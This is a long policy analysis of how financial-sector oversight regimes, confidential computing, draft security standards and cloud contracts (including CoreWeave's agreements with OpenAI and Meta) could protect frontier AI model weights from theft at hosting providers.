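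ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the authorities' first list, published in November 2025. The list has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. None of them mainly develops AI models.

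Each critical provider gets a "lead overseer", one of the three authorities, and a joint examination team that includes staff from national regulators. The overseer can demand documents, question employees and inspect premises. It assesses how the provider keeps its services running, keeps data confidential and physically secures its data centers. So an examiner may look at much of what an AI developer would like to see.

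The overseer then issues recommendations, for instance on encryption, software updates or the use of a risky subcontractor. The provider has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why it won't. The overseer can publicize a refusal but can't fine the provider for it. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the service.

Under DORA, financial penalties apply only to providers that withhold information, obstruct an inspection or fail to report what they have done about the recommendations. Article 35, in the copy published by Springlex (2022), allows a daily payment of up to 1 percent of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, until the provider complies or for at most six months. A provider with a turnover of $100 billion a year would pay up to about $2.7 million a day, or about $500 million over the full six months. This gives providers a good reason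 to cooperate with examiners, but a provider that cooperates fully and still loses a customer's data owes nothing under this article.

The overseer's powers are also weaker outside the EU. To inspect a data center there, it needs the provider's consent, and the other country's authorities must not object. An EU examiner would need this permission to enter a data center in West Virginia, for example, where Anthropic has been renting capacity. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited, even though the list names some of the providers' EU subsidiaries.

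### Britain's critical third parties

In Britain the Treasury chooses which providers are supervised directly, usually on the advice of the financial regulators. It may designate a supplier as a "critical third party" only if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, a test that Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* calls narrow. The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026, and cover subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

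The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee these companies jointly. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares the six fundamental rules for providers with the broad principles that bind British financial firms, such as acting with care and being open with regulators. More detailed requirements cover cyber resilience, the provider's own suppliers, changes to its systems and incident handling. The provider must test whether it could keep its critical services running in severe but plausible scenarios. It must also give the regulators an assessment of its own compliance within three months of designation and then every year.

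The regulators can demand information, commission a report from an outside expert, open an investigation and give the provider binding directions. They can't fine it. They can only censure it publicly or restrict its services to financial firms, up to a complete ban. A ban on Microsoft would hurt British banks at least as much as Microsoft, so the regulators would find it hard to impose one.

### The American law from 1962

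The US Bank Service Company Act lets regulators examine services provided to banks without first listing or designating the provider. PolicyRisk's *Regulation and examination of bank service companies* reproduces the main clause, under which regulators may examine a covered service as if the bank performed it on its own premises. The bank has to tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) conduct the examinations.

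The law is broad on paper, but *The Limits of the Bank Service Company Act* (Cunningham, 2024) finds limits in its scope, enforcement powers and transparency. It covers a list of services that Congress drew up with bookkeeping and check processing in mind. Richards, who managed the supervision of banks' technology at the Federal Reserve in the late 1990s, doubts in *Time to Admit the Limits of the Bank Service Company Act* that regulators could use their harsher tools, such as civil penalties, against a supplier. In that job, she was instructed to scale back supplier examinations or focus them on real risks, because some of her colleagues thought the examinations added little.

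### What the examiners have achieved so far

The United States has the longest record of supervising banks' technology providers, but the results aren't impressive. Richards counts only a handful of public enforcement actions, including one in 1999 over the payment company First Data's preparations for the year 2000 and a later one over disaster recovery planning at the software vendor Jack Henry. Public actions may understate the effect of supervision, because a provider can fix a fault quietly after an examination. But a 2023 audit at the FDIC found that the agency had no formal measures of whether its technology examinations worked. It also found that examination reports could take six months to reach the banks that used a provider, by which time many were out of date.

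In Europe, supervision has barely started. PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a first phase of draft plans, new examination teams and preparations for charging the providers fees. By early December 2026, the EU authorities had apparently announced no penalty payments, which DORA generally requires them to publish. Their recommendations go to the provider and to the regulators of its financial customers, so outsiders can't tell what the examiners have found. British oversight was then less than five months old.

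Two large outages have tested the new regimes. Google Cloud failed for several hours in October 2026, and much of Microsoft 365 was down for almost 24 hours on November 12 and 13. *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (Kehoe, 2026) traces the second outage to a software defect that Microsoft introduced in July in the servers that route traffic to its services. The defect surfaced when Microsoft moved Teams traffic onto a gateway that was already short of capacity. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the routing servers stopped responding. Microsoft found no sign of an attack. ITPro's *The latest Microsoft outage won’t be the last* cites an estimate that the Microsoft outage cost the world economy about $7 billion.

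Microsoft was under both European and British supervision at the time, but this is weak evidence against supervision, since the British regulators had been at work for only four months and an examiner is unlikely to find one defect among millions of lines of code. A week later, the European Central Bank responded with plans to review banks' dependence on cloud companies. According to Libnanews' *Banks*, the review focuses on whether a bank could maintain or restore its critical functions without the supplier. In Paris on December 2, a deputy governor of the Bank of France suggested that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security patches, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Patch deadlines would also help protect AI developers against thieves, but the review would not, because a developer that can switch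 to another host after a theft has still lost its weights.

### Two features that would matter for AI

All three regimes leave the bank fully responsible for its own security. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that financial firms must still check their suppliers and plan for their failure. In 2019 a hacker took data on about 100 million people that the American bank Capital One stored with Amazon. The OCC fined the bank $80 million and took no public action against Amazon. If an AI regime followed this pattern, the developer would keep the security duties that laws such as the EU's AI Act already give it, and regulators would also supervise the host.

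The second feature makes the transfer harder. Financial regulators supervise cloud companies mainly because an outage could stop payments. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* summarizes the 3,383 major incidents that EU financial firms reported for 2025. About half were system failures, 29 percent originated with suppliers, and only about 10 percent concerned cybersecurity. A 2021 American rule requires suppliers to warn their bank customers about a security incident that has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, a service for four hours or more. If an intelligence service copied a model's weights without disrupting service, a rule like this would not require a warning.

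DORA does contain one tool designed for such attackers. Large financial firms must regularly undergo "threat-led" penetration tests, in which testers study real attack groups and imitate them on live systems. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that suppliers of critical functions must take part. Several banks may share one test of a common supplier, so that it doesn't face a separate test from each of them. AI developers could likewise share a test of a common host. Such a test would go well beyond the ordinary audits that hosts show their customers, though it would have the same limits as other penetration tests.

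European regulators expect to add AI developers to their list. The official who directs DORA oversight said in Paris that these companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria, but gave no timetable (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026). In Britain, a parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). The four designations in July covered only cloud companies.

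Designation would do little to protect the model weights. Examiners would visit Anthropic or OpenAI as a supplier to banks, and would be concerned first with whether a bank's software keeps working if Claude or GPT goes down. British law limits oversight to the services a provider sells to the financial sector, so it covers Amazon's work for banks but not the machines Amazon rents to Anthropic for training.

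### A regime designed for frontier models

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes rules specifically for the hosts of frontier AI. Cloud providers would secure the models, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what kind of work it is, and cut off customers that break the law. Only the first of these roles is directly about theft. The paper argues that the danger of stolen or misused frontier models may warrant stronger security requirements for their hosts. Governments could make these requirements mandatory, as they have for data centers that handle health records or defense data.

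For enforcement, the paper suggests registration or a charter. An American company needs a charter as a bank or similar institution to take federally insured deposits. Similarly, a host might have to show that it meets the standard before it could take on frontier work. This would be a stronger sanction than anything in DORA, because it would apply before the host received a model's weights, and because losing the right to host frontier models would cost Amazon or Microsoft far more than a daily penalty.

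The rules would apply only above a threshold of computing power, so ordinary cloud companies and their customers would be exempt. The rules would also cover companies that train models in their own data centers, including Google. Heim and colleagues leave managed model services out of their definition of a compute provider, though they allow that regulators might want to include them. This leaves a gap in the protection of weights, because a regulator worried about theft would want to start with services such as Amazon Bedrock, where the developer depends most on its host.

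The other three roles can conflict with the first. The paper finds that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing it uses. Checking finer details, such as which data went into a model, currently requires access to the customer's code and data. A law requiring such checks would give more of the host's staff access to the systems that hold the weights. Heim and colleagues recognize this conflict and hope that new hardware will let a customer prove such facts without revealing the data.

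They offered the scheme as a concept for debate, and American policy has since moved away from it. Their case study was President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The closest later equivalent was an export rule that the Biden administration issued that same month, often called the AI Diffusion Framework. To get broad permission to send advanced chips to data centers abroad, cloud companies would have had to meet security requirements including FedRAMP's High standard, one step above the Moderate standard for defense contractors' clouds. The rule also restricted exports of the most capable models' weights. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule would have applied, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it.

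### What general cybersecurity law already asks of hosts

In Europe, a new regime would build on existing rules. The EU's NIS2 directive, which the Atlantic Council counts among Europe's untested new instruments, includes cloud and data center companies in one of the 18 critical sectors it covers. A large host must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, including controlling access, encrypting data where appropriate, checking its suppliers and planning for incidents. It must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

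NIS2 fits the theft of weights better than the financial rules do in some respects. An EU regulation on cloud companies' duties treats an incident as significant if a suspected attacker has compromised the confidentiality of data in the service, even if nothing stopped working. A host that noticed a theft of weights would therefore have to report it. National authorities can also inspect a large host without waiting for an incident, order security audits, and issue binding instructions. The maximum fine in each country must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

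The weak point of NIS2 is its standard of "appropriate" security. For a company that hosts frontier models, this could mean SL4 on RAND's scale, but NIS2 doesn't specify that level and no authority has publicly tied the standard to RAND's scale. A cloud company usually answers to the authority of the one EU country where it makes its main cybersecurity decisions. That authority would have to work out on its own what protection a frontier model needs, and then persuade a hyperscaler to pay for it.

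Britain has required cloud services to maintain basic security since 2018, but the regulator generally acts only after evidence of a problem. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still in Parliament when the Atlantic Council wrote in 2026, would go further. As introduced in November 2025, it would bring large data centers under the law, require a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours, and raise the maximum fine to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Like NIS2, the bill protects essential services in general and sets no special standard for hosts of AI models.

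### Objections to another supervisor

Amazon already answers to several examiners and auditors, and a new one might ask for the same documents in a different format. Regulators have tried to limit this duplication. DORA's overseers must take account of NIS2 and consult its authorities where necessary (Springlex, *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer*), and in January 2026 the EU and British regulators signed an agreement to cooperate. American banks would welcome more direct examination of their suppliers. Their lobby, CBA (2026), encouraged regulators to look to the Bank Service Company Act as a way of dealing with suppliers directly, presumably because each bank now has to review the same companies itself. An AI examiner should avoid duplication by accepting existing audits of ordinary controls, but it is still needed because none of the existing examiners has the job of finding out whether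 an intelligence service could copy a model.

Finding people who could answer that question is a bigger problem. Richards estimates that about 600 of the 10,000 or so American bank examiners specialize in technology. She recalls that examiners, whose skills were often outdated, would visit a global technology company every few years and tell it how often to change its passwords, a description she exaggerates only slightly. An examiner of frontier hosts would have to understand firmware, hardware tampering and how insiders are recruited, and developers and hosts compete for the same specialists. But there are few hosts to examine. The American program for the largest suppliers usually covered 12 to 20 companies, and a regime for frontier models might need to cover no more. Fees from the hosts, as under DORA, could pay for better salaries, and intelligence agencies could lend staff.

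Examination can also give false assurance. American regulators forbid banks and suppliers to disclose examination reports, and Richards thinks they were right to fear that suppliers would advertise the reports as a seal of approval. The FCA stresses that designating a supplier is not the same as authorizing it. A developer might vet a host less carefully if the government had inspected it, and keeping the findings from the developer would make this worse. An AI regulator would do better to share serious findings quickly with every developer that uses the host, while keeping them from the public.

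But a regulator that examined every host of frontier models would hold a list of the weaknesses in each, which an intelligence service could steal and use to choose its target. In April 2025 the OCC, one of the three agencies that examine banks' suppliers, told Congress that intruders had broken into its email and accessed highly sensitive information about the condition of banks. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly reduced the information they sent it electronically.

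The regulator can reduce this risk by leaving the documents with the provider. The Wall Street Journal reported that when Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon facility in Virginia in 2019, an Amazon employee accompanied them, and they could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but take nothing away. This protected Amazon's secrets but also let Amazon control what the examiners saw. They would have found it hard to compare Amazon with another host, or to check a year later whether it had fixed any problems they found.

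## The case for making the provider unable to reach the model

An examiner who sees only the documents Amazon chooses to show can't learn much about whether Amazon's staff could copy a model. That would matter less if the staff had no way to read the model's weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent them from doing so, using hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated while a chip works on it. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible AI security projects. Confidential computing came fourth for importance but didn't make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also takes into account how hard a project is.

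### One encrypted model, from storage to deletion

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sets out the design principles and risks of this approach. In its summary, Anthropic names the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt it. A model protected this way goes through five steps, and the developer still has to trust someone at each step.

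The developer first protects the weights in storage by encrypting them on its own machines before sending them to the host. It keeps the key in a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes encrypting the whole package, so that the model is unusable until it reaches an approved machine. But the developer has to trust whoever runs the key service, which is the host if the key is kept in the cloud's own service. Even if the key is kept elsewhere, an ordinary storage service may decrypt a file in the host's memory whenever the customer opens it. The developer therefore needs to ensure that only a protected chip ever decrypts the weights.

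The second step is attestation, which gives the developer evidence of what a server is running. As the server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of firmware and software, then signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the versions it has approved. The developer can then detect some kinds of neglect that the host could otherwise hide, such as failing to update its firmware.

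The developer has to trust that the chip maker has kept the built-in keys secret. It also has to trust whoever wrote the firmware, because a fingerprint identifies the firmware version but doesn't show that it is free of flaws. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, describes another weak point, a small separate processor in servers that lets administrators restart the machine, change its startup settings and install firmware remotely. If the attestation doesn't cover that processor, the developer may miss changes to it.

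In the third step, the key service encrypts the key so that only the attested chip can decrypt it, then sends it through the host, which can't read it. The developer has to trust the people who maintain its list of approved software, mostly its own employees, because anyone who can add a program to the list can have the key sent to that program. An intelligence service that recruits one of these people, or steals the right login, can get the weights without attacking the host.

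The fourth step is computation. The chip decrypts the weights in a protected area of its memory and blocks the rest of the server from accessing it. A frontier model needs many chips, so the links between them must be encrypted too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the server's main processor. The developer may therefore have to trust the processor's maker as well as Nvidia.

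It also has to trust the data center's staff, who can touch the machines. Researchers with physical access have defeated some protected hardware. Intel and AMD have responded that their products aren't designed to stop such attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chip makers leave physical attacks out of the threats they plan for. The host therefore still has to guard the building and screen technicians, and it still matters whether a developer's promises cover those technicians.

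The last step is deletion, when the chip has to erase the weights from its memory at the end of the job. The developer relies on firmware to do this. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an AI chip that doesn't clear its memory properly may leave remnants for the next tenant. Stored copies are easier to deal with because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless, including backups the host forgot to delete, as long as the key service does destroy the key and nobody copied it earlier.

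### When the host also makes the chip

Confidential computing moves much of the developer's trust from the host to the chip maker. This is a clear gain when they are separate companies, because an attacker who controls the host's administrative systems still can't read the weights. But Amazon and Google design some of the chips they rent to Anthropic. On those chips the host also writes firmware and issues the keys that sign the attestation, so the developer would be relying on the host's own evidence that the machine is secure. Confidential computing can still stop a technician acting alone on these chips, but it is much weaker against a spy on the chip team or a decision by the company itself to access the weights.

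Renting Nvidia's chips avoids this problem, but a flaw in their protection could expose models at every host that uses them. A developer that uses several kinds of chip also has more to check. Gekker and colleagues found no common standard for attestation across different makers' hardware, so each kind needs its own tools and list of approved versions.

### What the clouds offer

Amazon cites a 2023 review of its Nitro hardware by NCC Group, a security company it hired. NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine the claim that operators can't get in. The reviewers worked from documents and interviews with engineers, and they didn't test whether the machines in Amazon's data centers match the design.

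Since 2024, Microsoft has rented out virtual servers with confidential computing on both the main processor and an Nvidia AI chip. Its key service can withhold a key until a server passes attestation. At launch, each of these servers had only one AI chip, which is not enough for a frontier model.

Google's Private AI Compute, launched in 2025, runs Gemini on Google's own chips and aims to keep users' data from Google's staff. NCC Group reviewed that system too, and judged that Google had limited the risk of exposure well, unless Google as an organization decided to expose the data. The system protects users' data rather than another developer's weights, but a developer that rented Google's chips would face the same risk that Google itself might decide to expose what it was protecting.

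According to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to make confidential computing routine for running models. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027. The post argues that a thief would then have to break the same protections to steal the weights as to read users' private questions.

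The broadest promise is CoreWeave's "Zero Trust AI Framework," announced in October 2026 with six controls. The table separates what CoreWeave says exists from what it plans.

| Control | What it is supposed to do | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Customers keep the keys to their stored data in their own key systems | Described as existing |
| Support access | Staff get access only when the customer approves it for a particular task | Described as existing |
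| Attestation | Customers can require evidence about a machine before releasing a key | Described as existing |
| Protection in use | Hardware shields models and data while chips work on them | Planned, first on some bare metal servers |
| Use of customer data | CoreWeave doesn't train its own models on customers' data or weights | A statement of policy |
| Network | Encryption protects data crossing CoreWeave's backbone | Described as existing |

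The control that would keep CoreWeave from reading a model while it runs is still planned. It depends on Nvidia's Rubin hardware, which CoreWeave expected to receive in the last quarter of 2026. Until the control works, a developer can keep its stored weights secret from CoreWeave but still has to trust CoreWeave with the running copy.

CoreWeave argues that customers shouldn't have to rely on a provider's promises, but its announcement is itself a set of promises and cites no outside test of the framework. It cites a top ranking of AI clouds by the research company SemiAnalysis, but that ranking doesn't test whether CoreWeave's staff can reach a model, and it may partly reflect weak security at competitors. SemiAnalysis' *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security* reports "security horror stories" found while testing specialist AI clouds. A developer that needs capacity from such clouds has the most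 to gain from shutting the host out, but these hosts may also be the least able to build the system properly.

### What the SL5 draft requires

The first draft of the SL5 task force's standard, dated March 2026, combines confidential computing with strict control of the building. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and mainly has in mind a developer close to automating AI research.

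The draft calls for a network with no outside connections. Inside it, "Weight Enclaves" hold the models that need the most protection, and only tested and signed code may run there. Each enclave must fit in one building. The buildings follow American government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with no wireless devices, double sets of interlocking doors, and shielding against signals that leak from equipment. The AI chips must keep the weights safe even if an attacker controls the server or tampers with the hardware. Current commercial chips don't meet this requirement, and Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to negotiate with chip makers while new chips are still being designed.

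The draft also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, using hardware that software can't override. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second (both figures are invented). A thief who had defeated every other protection would need about 230 days to send the weights out. But the same limit allows only about 25,000 tokens of ordinary text a second, enough to serve about 500 people at 50 tokens a second each. A developer could build more enclaves to serve more people, but a thief inside several could take a different part of the model from each and finish sooner.

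This is a serious obstacle to selling a model to the public. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart asked whether developers could keep running models for users at SL5 at all. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that engineers could build today with proven technology, including links that physically carry data in only one direction. But the design has limited connectivity and fixed software, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

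The SL5 draft places nearly all of its requirements on "the organization" rather than dividing them between developer and host. The organization must write security requirements into its contracts, state who is responsible for what, and have contractors pass the requirements on to their own suppliers. In practice, this comes close to making the developer responsible for meeting all the requirements. The organization's own security chief would certify its buildings, though the task force lists as an open question whether such self-certification gives real assurance.

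NIST's draft, by contrast, treats the developer, the host and the users as three parties that each have reason to distrust the others. The draft emphasizes the host's obligations more, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley. But the draft leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to separate work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that developers and data centers have to follow standards written for ordinary data centers or improvise their own.

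An SL5 developer would still need a lot from its host, as repairs show. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in a large AI data center fails daily and sometimes hourly. Under the SL5 draft, two people with the organization's highest private clearance must be present in the protected area at all times, and one of them must escort any technician who lacks that clearance. A developer in a rented building would have to vet the host's technicians to that level or station its own people there around the clock.

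### A vault for the weights

Gekker and colleagues also propose a more radical device, the *secure weight module*, which would store the weights and do all the computation inside one tamper-resistant case. Their experts ranked it eighth for importance. Banks use similar devices for cryptographic keys, but this one would need to contain a full AI chip. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands, such as a request for an answer. The chip's wiring would keep the weights separate from the area that handles questions and answers.

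Confidential computing on ordinary servers depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A simpler module would have fewer places for such flaws, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it work as intended. The module is also meant to resist physical attack by a state, which commercial chips are not designed to do.

Nobody has built such a module. Companies that specialize in tamper resistance estimate that developing protection against states would by itself take 18 months to 4 years, and Gekker and colleagues expect the full module to take several years. The proposed chip would run finished models but not train them, so the copies used in training would need other protection. A rival could still imitate a model by training its own on that model's answers. Somebody also has to hold the keys that identify genuine modules.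 In today's systems the hardware vendor holds such keys by default, but Gekker and colleagues suggest that weight modules may need a different arrangement.

### What it costs

Confidential computing may slow a model only modestly. Researchers at Phala Network, which sells the technology, reported in 2024 that it slowed typical requests on a single Nvidia H100 chip by less than 7 percent, and larger models hardly at all. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data in and out of the chip. A frontier model constantly passes data among many chips, so a test on one chip is weak evidence of how much such a model would slow down.

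If the slowdown were 7 percent, a company with Anthropic's bill for serving customers (at most about $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026) would pay roughly $170 million more every six months. Extending the protection to training and research would bring the total to around $630 million. Both sums are small next to the $10 billion loss in the earlier example, provided the protection prevents a theft that was at all likely. Whether it would prevent such a theft is harder to estimate than its cost.

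The greater burden may be engineers' time. Gekker and colleagues say a wide gap remains between demonstrations and everyday systems. Companies have trouble managing keys at scale and investigating a fault or break-in when they can't look inside the protected area. A host that can't see the weights also may not see a thief who has reached them. Most current projects cover running models, and training gets less attention.

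### When the provider runs the model

In a managed model service, the provider operates the model by design, so shutting the provider out would mean reorganizing the service. The provider could start the servers, pass on customers' questions and collect payment, while the developer's signed software ran inside protected hardware. The developer would use its own key service to control which machines could decrypt the weights. Gekker and colleagues see this as a way for the two companies to offer a service together without revealing their secrets to each other.

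On Bedrock, by contrast, AWS's own team operates the accounts that hold the model. If that team also controlled the keys and the list of approved software, confidential computing would protect the weights from other AWS employees but not from that team.

Handing those controls to the developer would close this gap, but AWS would then be selling a service that its own engineers couldn't fully inspect or repair. The developer could also shut the service down by withholding a key. Customers chose Bedrock partly so that the developer wouldn't see their prompts, and sealed software from the developer might send those prompts out. Red Hat therefore argues that attestation has to be mutual, with checks that protect both the model and the customer's data. Each software update would then need approval from the developer and from customers, or from someone they both trust.

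## What the contracts say about who pays after a theft

Sealed hardware makes theft less likely but cannot rule it out, so the developer and its host still have to agree in advance on who bears the loss. The host can cap its liability. It can also add an exclusion, which removes its liability for whole kinds of loss, usually lost revenue and other indirect losses, known as consequential damages. A disclaimer states that the host never made a particular promise, such as that data will stay secure.

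### The terms an ordinary customer gets

Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish standard terms for customers who don't negotiate. In 2025, these terms limited each company's liability to roughly what the customer had paid for the service in the twelve months before the incident. All three companies also excluded liability for lost revenue and profits.

Amazon also excluded liability for the value of the customer's content, which for an AI developer includes the weights. It accepted responsibility for unauthorized access to an account only to the extent that its own breach of the agreement caused the access. Microsoft lifted its liability cap for breaches of confidentiality, but kept it for anything related to customer data. Google accepted unlimited liability for infringing a customer's intellectual property, but a host's failure to stop a theft is probably not infringement.

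Under CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), the customer is solely responsible for any unauthorized access to its account, and CoreWeave accepts no liability for customer data. CoreWeave provides the service "as is" and promises to tell customers promptly about a data incident, but such a notice is not an admission of fault.

The cap is the harshest of these terms for a small customer, but a frontier developer pays so much that a cap of twelve months' fees could be very high. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon averages $11 billion a year. It also expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times, or about $37 billion a year. If those agreements used the standard formula, either cap would exceed the $10 billion loss in the earlier example. The exclusions would still leave Anthropic with most of that loss, because it would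 mainly lose revenue and its lead over competitors. But companies of this size negotiate their own terms, and the reported figures don't show whether Anthropic's agreements have such a cap.

### What OpenAI negotiated

CoreWeave, a listed company, has filed two of its negotiated contracts with the US securities regulator. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare metal servers. Its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from December 2023, covers a wider range of services. CoreWeave blacked out the amounts of the liability caps in both, and the filed copies list the security exhibits without reproducing them.

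Under section 4(b) of the OpenAI contract, OpenAI is solely responsible for securing its environment (whatever it runs on the servers) and the data in it, including the weights. This does not apply to the extent that CoreWeave or a subcontractor caused an incident by breaching the "Security Standards".

Section 4(g) defines those standards. CoreWeave must protect OpenAI's data at least as rigorously as its own and other customers', follow the measures in the security exhibit, and keep up with industry standards for similar commercial clouds. The contract gives SOC 2 and ISO as examples, though the exhibit may be stricter.

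If OpenAI later wants more protection, section 4(g) treats this as a request for a new feature under section 2(b). CoreWeave must provide the feature unless that is technologically or commercially impracticable, but the companies must first agree on an order, and OpenAI pays the cost plus a margin. If CoreWeave refuses and OpenAI disagrees, they meet within ten days to look for an alternative. It is reasonable for OpenAI to pay, since it knows best what the model is worth. But CoreWeave has no duty to provide protection at RAND's SL4 unless OpenAI orders it or the exhibit already requires it.

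Unlike Amazon's customers, OpenAI has a right to test its host's own systems for weaknesses, provided it gives CoreWeave the results and takes care not to cause an incident. CoreWeave must monitor its systems for suspicious activity, report incidents without undue delay and preserve the evidence, which could decide who pays after a theft.

Section 8 sets a general cap on what each company can owe the other, and a separate security cap for breaches of the Security Standards or of OpenAI's own security duties. Companies usually agree on a higher cap for security than for other breaches, but the figures here are blacked out. Neither the cap nor the exclusion of lost revenue and consequential damages applies to gross negligence, willful misconduct or breaches of confidentiality.

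The companies also agreed to treat certain losses as direct, so neither can argue that they are consequential. These include government fines, the cost of notifying people whose data leaked, and damages from a disclosure of OpenAI's data that CoreWeave caused by breaching its confidentiality duties.

Section 9 deals with claims by outsiders. Suppose a state used a stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and the hospital sued OpenAI. CoreWeave would have to defend OpenAI and cover its costs to the extent that a breach of the Security Standards caused the theft. If OpenAI had also breached its security duties, each company would bear a share set by a court or by agreement between them. The security cap applies to CoreWeave's share. CBS News reports that Anthropic warned investors about the risk of lawsuits over harm from a model.

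This procedure for dividing the blame covers only outsiders' claims. A court would probably divide the blame for OpenAI's own loss in a similar way, because section 4(b) uses the words "to the extent".

### What Meta negotiated

Meta accepted weaker protection than OpenAI did. CoreWeave must follow industry practice, encrypt Meta's data in storage and in transit, and comply with a security exhibit. If Meta asks for an additional feature that CoreWeave finds feasible, CoreWeave "may choose" to provide it for a fee, whereas it generally has to provide what OpenAI asks for.

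The Meta contract also has a general liability cap and a separate cap for breaches of the privacy and security sections. Section 9(c) removes the caps for breaches of confidentiality, and the contract's definition of confidential information includes data that Meta stores on the service. But under the last sentence of that section, a breach of the privacy or security sections "shall not constitute a breach of Section 7 (Confidentiality)". Without that sentence, Meta could have argued that a theft of its weights was a breach of confidentiality, for which CoreWeave's liability was unlimited. Microsoft's standard terms have much the same effect because they keep customer data under the cap.

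If Meta could prove a breach of confidentiality, the liability cap would no longer apply, but Meta still couldn't recover lost profits, revenue or goodwill unless a blacked-out passage in section 9(c) changes that. The legible exceptions don't include gross negligence.

If the hospital in the earlier example sued Meta, CoreWeave would not have to defend Meta, because its duty to defend covers only claims that CoreWeave's service violated someone's intellectual property or contractual rights. CoreWeave also warrants that it won't materially decrease the security of the service, but if it does, Meta's only remedies under that warranty are to end the contract and recover prepaid fees. Meta would do better to sue over a breach of the contract's security section.

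The two contracts may differ because of their dates. In 2023, Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models, so it had less to lose from a theft than OpenAI had in 2025. OpenAI may also have bargained harder. Two contracts with one host are too few to show what other developers have obtained.

### One theft, three routes

Suppose an intelligence service copies a model's weights from servers at CoreWeave. The table shows who would probably pay for the developer's own loss, depending on how the thief got in.

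| Route | OpenAI's contract | Meta's contract |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's account, using a stolen password | OpenAI | Meta |
| CoreWeave's systems, after CoreWeave breached its security standards | CoreWeave for direct losses, up to the security cap; possibly more for gross negligence or a breach of confidentiality | CoreWeave for direct losses, up to the security cap |
| CoreWeave's systems, although CoreWeave met its standards | OpenAI | Meta |

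If the thief gets in through the developer's own account, Meta has almost no argument that CoreWeave should pay, because CoreWeave disclaims liability for data lost through the actions of anyone who uses Meta's passwords, "whether authorized or not". OpenAI has a slightly stronger case, because it could argue that CoreWeave should have noticed a very large file moving across its network. But the duty to watch for suspicious activity appears in section 4(g) after the sentence that defines the Security Standards. CoreWeave could therefore argue that the duty isn't one of those standards, and that failing to notice the transfer doesn't trigger the exception in section 4(b). OpenAI might also owe CoreWeave money if poor password security let the thief damage CoreWeave's systems.

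The biggest dispute would arise if the provider had breached its standards, because OpenAI would try to escape the security cap by calling the theft a breach of confidentiality. Section 6 requires CoreWeave to protect OpenAI's confidential information from outsiders at least as carefully as it protects its own most important secrets.

CoreWeave could reply that section 6 covers information that OpenAI disclosed to it or that it obtained by inspection or observation. On bare-metal servers, OpenAI keeps the weights in its own environment, which CoreWeave's staff ordinarily can't log in to. CoreWeave could add that a cap on liability for security breaches would have little purpose if every breach that let a thief copy data also counted as a breach of confidentiality, for which liability is uncapped.

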